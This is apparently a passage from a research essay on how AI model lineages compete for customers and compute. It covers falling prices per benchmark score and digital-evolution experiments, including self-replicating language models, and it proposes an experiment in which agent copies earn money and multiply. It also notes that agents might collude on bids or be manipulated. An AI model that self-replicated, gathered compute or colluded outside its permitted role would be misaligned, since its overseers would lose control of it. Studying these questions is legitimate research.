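In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that AI was becoming 13 times cheaper a year, this time counting the tokens each model needed. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes how Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached one score on the science questions at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

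The cost of achieving a given score falls more slowly over time. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that it fell by an average of 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. If each rate lasted a year, the first would make AI about 75 times cheaper and the second less than five times. One explanation, which the report did not test, is that the first developer to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up. That would fit Hanson's calculation for the best clan. Training models specifically for the tests may also exaggerate the fall.

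Prices across the whole market fell much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 listed prices with an estimate of each model's capability from 64 benchmarks. At a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Almost all of the fall came from new models that were more capable at similar prices, rather than from price cuts on models already on sale. Models that arrived in two of those months accounted for half of the total change.

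| Study | What it measures at fixed performance | How many times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price of a million tokens | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark | About 5 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Lowest cost of reaching a score | 13 |
| Zhu | Typical listed price of a million tokens | About 1.7 |

The studies cover different periods and tests, and a buyer who always takes the cheapest model saves more than one who pays a typical price. The difference between lowest and typical prices can't fully explain why the results differ, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data for models above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.3 a year.

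Zhu reaches no conclusion about the price of completed tasks. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a result, but the November revision withdrew it. Zhu measured the number of tokens each model used per task only once, in July or August 2026, and had to apply those figures to all the earlier months. In the longest series, the estimates ranged from a 46 percent fall each year to a fourfold rise. Zhu and the other three studies in the table also leave out what a wrong answer costs the buyer, so none of them gives the full cost per completed task.

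Zhu's paper also shows why agreeing on which models are better doesn't settle which are cheaper for their ability. Six benchmarks showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing those benchmarks left the order of the models almost unchanged but changed the distances between them, and under one method it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 59 percent to 32 percent.

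The same problem can reverse a comparison between two lineages. Suppose one model scores 2 and costs $1.00, while another scores 1 and costs $0.60. The first is cheaper per point, at $0.50 against $0.60. If a corrected test scores them 1.5 and 1, the first still ranks higher in ability, but it now costs $0.67 per point, so the second is cheaper. Cost per completed task avoids this problem because it counts tasks instead of points.

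### Whether buyers choose the cheapest model

Lower cost can exclude a rival only if it brings in customers or chips the rival would otherwise have had. In the R* model, a species that needs less phosphate benefits automatically, but an AI lineage that does a task more cheaply has to pass on some of the saving, and buyers have to notice and respond.

The response must be very strong for the cheaper lineage to take everything. Suppose two lineages, A and B, divide the customers according to their prices, with σ (sigma) measuring how strongly buyers respond:

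A's customers ÷ B's customers = (B's price ÷ A's price)^σ

If A is 10 percent cheaper and σ is 1, A gets about 53 percent of the customers. With a σ of 10 it gets 74 percent, and with a σ of 50 it gets 99.5 percent. B always keeps some customers, but it survives only if they pay enough to fund the training of a successor.

The available evidence shows only roughly how strongly buyers respond to price. Zhu cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found large price differences between models of comparable capability in data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. These differences suggest that buyers don't always take the cheapest model of a given capability, since the more expensive ones would otherwise have lost their customers or cut their prices. But models with similar benchmark scores can differ in speed or reliability, and buyers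 may have good reasons to pay for those differences.

Zhu's own calculations for 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025 suggest that customers responded somewhat to value for money. The price of a fixed level of capability fell about 86 percent a year when every model counted equally, and about 95 percent when models were weighted by use. The faster fall could mean that customers moved towards models that offered more for the money, or just that they preferred new models. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, and OpenRouter's customers can probably switch models more easily than most customers can.

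Developers seem to think price matters. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in 2026. Yet of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72 percent kept the same lowest list price. An owner who wants to undercut a rival more often releases a new model than cuts the price of an existing one, or perhaps offers an unlisted private discount.

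Switching models costs money and carries risks. Tom's Hardware mentions the need to check that a new model performs as its benchmarks suggest, and the risk of bugs, privacy problems and later price rises. Suppose a company buys 10,000 tasks a month and could save five cents on each by switching. It would save $500 a month, so spending $3,000 on tests and new software would be worthwhile only if the saving lasted more than six months. In Epoch AI's token data, Anthropic had the lowest price at GPT-4's level of performance for about two months and Mistral for one week.

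Slow switching and short leads could therefore keep several lineages in business even if every buyer cares about cost. If a fifth of a market's buyers reconsider their choice each quarter, a lineage that is cheapest for two months gains only about 14 percent of its rivals' customers. Another lineage may then become cheapest and start to take customers from it.

### A simulated market without prices

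In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best model wins the most customers. They simulated ten users who chose among AI models to answer factual questions. In each round, five users picked a model, mostly based on past experience but occasionally at random. These users then updated their preferences based only on whether the answer was correct. Six models competed for 100 rounds, and a seventh joined for the next 100.

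The experiment had two versions, with a different model arriving late in each. The table gives four of the seven models' shares of the questions in the second 100 rounds, when all seven were available in both versions.

| Model | Benchmark score | Share if Qwen3 arrived late | Share if DeepSeek V3.2 arrived late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 29.4% | 15.8% |
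| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Qwen3 had the highest score and the largest share in both versions, but its share was much larger when it was present from the start. Llama and DeepSeek had almost the same score, yet DeepSeek received more than twice as many questions. Users who learn from a few experiences can send very different numbers of questions to models with similar scores.

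This is weak evidence against the R* rule, in which the order of arrival doesn't affect the eventual winner. Each half of the simulation had only 500 questions, and Qwen3 might have caught up in a longer run. No model could go out of business, since none had costs to cover. The users also chose without regard to price, so the result doesn't directly show how they respond to cost. Giving each model a price and each user a budget would make the simulation a much better test.

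Buyers may become more sensitive to price if they let AI agents choose for them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect such agents to compare products and check prices, which would reduce search effort and could intensify competition. If an agent compared the cost per completed task every day, even a brief cost advantage would be valuable. But Hadfield and Koh also warn that agents may misunderstand what their users want, favour certain marketplaces or be manipulated by third parties. If many agents shared the same bias, a lineage could gain customers without being the cheapest or the best.

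## What happens when self-copying programs compete for computing time

In a market, a cheap AI lineage gains only if customers notice and care that it is cheap. Experimenters can leave customers out by studying programs that need computing time to copy themselves. Most of these programs are far simpler than AI agents, but the experiments are among the closest existing parallels to AI lineages competing for compute.

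### Tierra: short programs and parasites

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a virtual computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Its programs need processor time to run and memory to hold their copies. The operating system gives each program a short slice of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80 percent full, the system begins deleting programs, starting with old ones and those that have made many errors. The programs mutate through random changes to their code.

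Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which took 839 steps to make its first copy. When every program received equal slices of computing time, shorter programs finished copying sooner and took over. The shortest had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps per copy. Other runs stopped improving at 27 or 30 instructions, so competition did not always produce the most efficient program possible.

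Short programs won only because of how Ray had set the slices. Size made no difference when slices were proportional to a program's length, but long programs had the advantage when slices grew faster than length, and in one run programs reached more than 23,000 instructions. In Tierra, as in the third view, the rule for allocating compute helped determine which programs won. One program evolved a way to double its share of processor time, although this added three steps to each pass through its copying loop.

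Ray also turned mutation off and set programs of different lengths against one another, with time slices that favoured short ones. A program of 79 instructions eliminated one of 93 after about six million steps. It eliminated one of 89 in under a million, because that program needed about 40 percent more steps than normal to copy itself. The number of steps a program needed to copy itself therefore mattered more than its length. Against programs of 80 or 81 instructions, neither program eliminated the other, and the two populations repeated the same small cycle. The R* rule would predict a slow win for the program that needed less computing time per copy, but with only a few hundred programs taking turns, such a small difference may have had no effect.

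Parasites appeared within the first few million steps of a typical run. A mutation could make a program measure its own length incorrectly and produce offspring of only 45 instructions, without the code for copying. These parasites could multiply by running a neighbour's copying code, and they copied themselves faster than their hosts did. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find copying code and died out, and the hosts recovered. Other programs evolved resistance, and some captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

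The parasites also slowed exclusion. When Ray ran programs of 20 different lengths together, only the eight shortest remained after 30 million steps. With a parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. The R* rule assumes that competitors interact only through consumption. That assumption failed in Tierra, although nobody had designed the programs to interact in other ways. A rough counterpart among AI lineages would be a model trained on a rival's answers, which may be cheap to make but depends on the rival for what it learns.

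### Avida: one resource or several

Researchers at Caltech created a similar system, Avida, in 1993. Adami writes in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* that processor time is the one resource every Avida program needs. In the standard version, programs earn extra time by doing logical calculations, and the reward stays the same however many programs do them. Each new copy can overwrite an existing program, so slow copiers risk disappearing before they reproduce. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021) explains that stable communities also need several survival strategies that can coexist.

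In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues linked each of nine calculations to its own exhaustible resource, so the reward for a calculation fell as more programs did it. Cooper and Ofria had described this set-up two years earlier. Chow and colleagues kept the population at 3,000 well-mixed programs and changed only how fast the nine resources flowed in, with 25 runs at each rate. The fastest rate was about a million times the slowest.

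| Supply of each resource | Types of program that persisted | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | One | Only the basic energy that every program received |
| Intermediate | Several, with six the most in any run | Different combinations of the nine resources |
| Highest | One | The resources for the simplest calculations |

At the lowest supply, the rewards were too small to make up for the computing that the calculations required. In Tilman's terms, the supply was below the R* of any program that might have depended on those resources. At intermediate supply, a resource that few programs used gave each of them a large reward, so a rare type could increase. At the highest supply, the resources no longer limited any program, so the programs competed only for the 3,000 places, and the fastest copier took them all. The same thing happened in the second view's example with lineages X and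 Y, where doubling both compute and oversight left customers as the only scarce resource.

In one run with six types, Chow and colleagues switched off mutation and reintroduced each type in small numbers. Every type recovered, so the types were coexisting rather than slowly excluding one another. One type lived on a single resource and another used five, and each used more of at least one resource than any other type did. Six types on nine resources is within the limit that Tilman's theory sets.

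These runs support the second view's claim that several competitors can coexist when several resources are scarce. They are weaker evidence about which competitors will survive. How types divided the resources varied from run to run without an obvious pattern, and Chow and colleagues did not try to predict a winner by measuring each type separately. Occasionally a new type displaced two existing ones at once, and a capable generalist AI lineage might displace specialised ones in a similar way.

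### Language models that train their own offspring

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) ran evolution experiments with tiny language models instead of short lists of instructions. Each model writes out a text that serves as its genome. The text runs as a program in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and trains a new model to write the same text. If the new model makes a mistake when it writes, its offspring inherit the mistake. Some lines of the genome set the network's size and how fast it learns, so a mutation there can change how well a model copies without breaking the program.

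The experiment began with an ancestor that was deliberately poor at copying itself and made exact copies only 5.5 percent of the time. Each generation had 100 organisms, and each organism received 40 TFLOP of computation, where one TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. An organism used some of this to train itself, then used 1 TFLOP for each offspring. The ancestor's training took 15.6 TFLOP, which left enough for 24 offspring. The sandbox pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random to form the next generation. Offspring that didn't work took up places in that generation but left no descendants.

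For three generations, only about a tenth of the organisms worked. Two mutations then spread through the whole population, and after 16 generations organisms made exact copies 92 percent of the time. The last column below shows the total computing time an organism used divided by the number of exact copies it made.

| Organism | Training (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies | TFLOP per exact copy |
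|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 | 19.8 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 | 3.3 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 | 1.9 |

The first mutation made training more expensive and left enough for only 21 offspring, but it spread because many more of them were exact copies. Cost per completed task counts failures in the same way. (Some inexact copies also work, so the cost of a working copy was a little lower than the table shows.)

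In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents only by how little computing their training used, without checking whether the training worked. One mutant had destroyed the lines that controlled its training, so it barely trained and used very little computing. In generation 17, it was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

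Natural selection in a chemostat cannot keep favoring a cell that produces only dead offspring, because the cell leaves no descendants to compete. In the R* formula, its growth rate is zero at every resource level, so it has no R*. The nearest commercial equivalent to favoring such a cell is a buyer who picks the lowest price per attempt and never checks the answers.

Hintze followed a separate single lineage, selecting for both accuracy and low computation. At each step, he tested two offspring and kept the one that better combined working copies with low computation. The computation needed per copy fell from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026, more than 20,000-fold. The lineage lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates different parts of a text to one another, because a model can recite a fixed text without it. It also lost about 40 percent of a short story that it carried but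 never used, which reduced the computation needed for every later copy.

In another lineage, Hintze selected only for skill at a simple game of catching falling blocks. The lineage came to play perfectly in 107 steps, but an early mutation doubled the computation needed to make a copy, from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP, and selection did not remove it. The computation per copy falls only when the selection rule counts it, which is also why it matters whether people or an open environment determines which AI systems multiply.

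### Equal rations are different from a shared supply

Hintze's population experiment tested efficient use of computing under a fixed ration, but not the full R* rule. Each organism received 40 TFLOP regardless of how much its rivals used, so none could reduce another's supply. They competed only for the 100 places in the next generation.

Rationing also limited how much an organism could gain by needing less training. One that needed no training could have produced 40 offspring instead of the ancestor's 24, a gain of two-thirds. Perfect copying would have given the ancestor about 18 times as many exact copies, so accuracy was much more valuable than reducing training, at least at the start.

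A shared supply could have produced a different winner. A hypothetical rival that needs only 2 TFLOP of training but copies itself exactly just 30 percent of the time would make about 11 exact copies with a ration of 40 TFLOP. The organism with both mutations makes 21, so the rival would lose.

Now let all working organisms divide 4,000 TFLOP equally in each generation, with no limit on their numbers. As they multiply, each one's share shrinks. The smallest share with which an organism can replace itself corresponds to R*:

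break-even share = training cost + (cost per offspring ÷ fraction that are exact copies)

This is 14.5 + 1/0.84, or 15.7 TFLOP, for the organism with both mutations and 2 + 1/0.3, or 5.3 TFLOP, for the rival. The first organism alone would settle at a population of about 255, each receiving 15.7 TFLOP. With that share, a newly arrived rival leaves about four working offspring, and its descendants multiply until the share falls to 5.3 TFLOP, which is too little for the first organism even to finish training.

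A company that gives each of its models a fixed computing budget is rationing computing time, while an open market for chip-hours is closer to a shared supply. A lineage could therefore outcompete another inside a company but lose to it in the open market.

### Exact copies do not evolve

An operator who wants another copy of an AI agent copies the file that holds the model's weights instead of training a new model. Copying takes few resources and is exact. Because the copies are identical, selection among them cannot improve the lineage. The lineage can still displace another or lose to it, because the R* rule depends only on competitors having different requirements. Fixed requirements also make the outcome easier to forecast than in a long trial with microbes, where R* may evolve.

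Hintze tested whether random changes to the weights could restore evolution. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's weights and altered a few of them. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Their average score on the block-catching game rose from 50 percent to no more than 60. At the highest rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated. Twelve others survived by disabling the line of code that caused the mutations, and then made exact copies. This change spread because its carriers' offspring had no fatal new mutations. Selection can therefore favour exact copying, even though exact copying ends adaptation.

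A language model can also teach its offspring, but that is expensive. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a real model with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parent generated text, and a new model that started with random parameters learned to imitate the parent's predictions. Generating about 2 billion tokens and training on them took roughly two days on an Nvidia H200, which costs $100 to $200 to rent for that time, or three days on a high-end gaming card. On standard tests, the child kept about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing.

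Additional teaching produced smaller and smaller improvements. Training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a population of 100 would occupy one gaming card for about four and a half years. Hintze estimates that even 100 billion tokens would leave a child well short of its parent, but his measurements stop at 2 billion, so they cannot establish where the improvement would end. He concludes that language models evolving on their own and competing for compute and energy are still far off; for now, AI lineages change because developers pay to train successors.

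### Programs that must earn their energy

In Hintze's experiments, organisms received computing time whether or not they did anything useful. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, made programs work for some of it. The experiment started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, which interacted in pairs over many rounds. Every instruction used one unit of energy, and a program reproduced by overwriting its partner with its own code. Programs that could copy themselves emerged from the random code without a designed ancestor.

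At first every program received 24 units of energy per round. Programs could also steal from their partners, but a fifth of what they took was lost. Stealing remained uncommon, even though a thief gained more energy from an encounter than a non-thief. Jha and colleagues explain that theft reduced the energy available to the pair and slowed both programs, so thieves often failed to finish copying themselves. The energy lost in theft does not fully explain why stealing was uncommon, because in a further experiment the average proportion of thieves stayed at around a fifth when the efficiency of stealing was raised from 25 to 95 percent.

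The experimenters then gave free energy only to programs whose reserves had fallen below a threshold. Programs above the threshold could get more energy only by adding two numbers correctly. The lower the threshold, the more often programs solved the sums. An AI agent that must work to pay for its chips is in a similar position, so this is useful evidence that scarcity can select for work that brings in resources as well as for copying that uses little energy.

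Programs could choose between a calculation that rewarded only themselves and a joint one that also rewarded their partner. If both chose the joint calculation, each got a reward 20 percent larger than if both worked alone, but a program could get even more by working alone while its partner chose the joint calculation. The programs mostly settled on the joint calculation anyway, and did so more reliably when they interacted only with their neighbours.

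The experiment did not test the R* rule, because the energy reward for a correct sum stayed the same however many programs solved it. Programs reduced one another's energy only by stealing it. Programs with more energy also ran faster, since a program with three-quarters of a pair's combined energy had a three-quarters chance of executing each next instruction. This matches the case in Langley's model where resources are proportional to capability.

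### A direct test with AI agents

A direct test would measure each lineage of AI agents alone, predict the winner from those measurements, and then have the lineages compete for one supply of compute. The experimenter could use models with public weights, a fixed set of 100 chips and plenty of tasks that software can check. Copies would earn a fixed payment for each correct answer and bid for chip-hours. When a copy had saved a set amount, the experimenter's software would start another copy of it, and it would delete any copy that ran out of money. The agents would not need internet access or the ability to copy themselves.

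Each lineage would first run alone until its population size stopped changing. The price of a chip-hour at that point is the lineage's break-even bid. Adding only chips, and then only tasks, would show whether compute is the limiting resource.

The invented lineages A and B illustrate what a forecast might look like. At $2 a task, A can pay up to $3.60 for a chip-hour and B up to $5.00. Suppose a new copy costs $20 to start and one copy of B joins 99 copies of A. While the price stays at $3.60, B makes a profit of $1.40 per chip-hour, so its numbers double about every 14 hours and it fills all 100 chips in about four days. If B could bid only $3.65, filling the chips would take almost four months, so the first trials should use lineages with clearly different bids.

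The forecast should also include a change of winner from B to A if the payment falls to $0.70 a task, because A can then bid up to $1.00 and B only $0.67. If the same lineage wins at both payments, something other than its break-even bid probably explains its success. Some runs should start with mostly A and others with mostly B.

If software bid each copy's known limit, the contest would only repeat this arithmetic, so the agents should choose their own tasks and bids, as they might in a real market. One lineage might take all the easy tasks, which would raise the other's costs, or two lineages might learn to keep their bids low. Price records would help reveal such behaviour. If A declined while a chip-hour still cost less than $3.60, the price of compute could not be the reason.

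Changing one rule at a time would also test the other views. Giving every copy the same ration would show whether the shared supply affects the result. Limiting the time available for checking answers would add a second scarce resource. The experimenter could then predict the range of supply ratios in which both lineages persist. Reserving half the chips for A would show how long a lineage that needs more computing time per unit of work can last when its owner protects it.

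In the most expensive version, each lineage would have to save enough to train a successor before its current model went out of date, and would disappear if it could not. This would show whether an early arrival can keep a rival with lower full costs from getting started.
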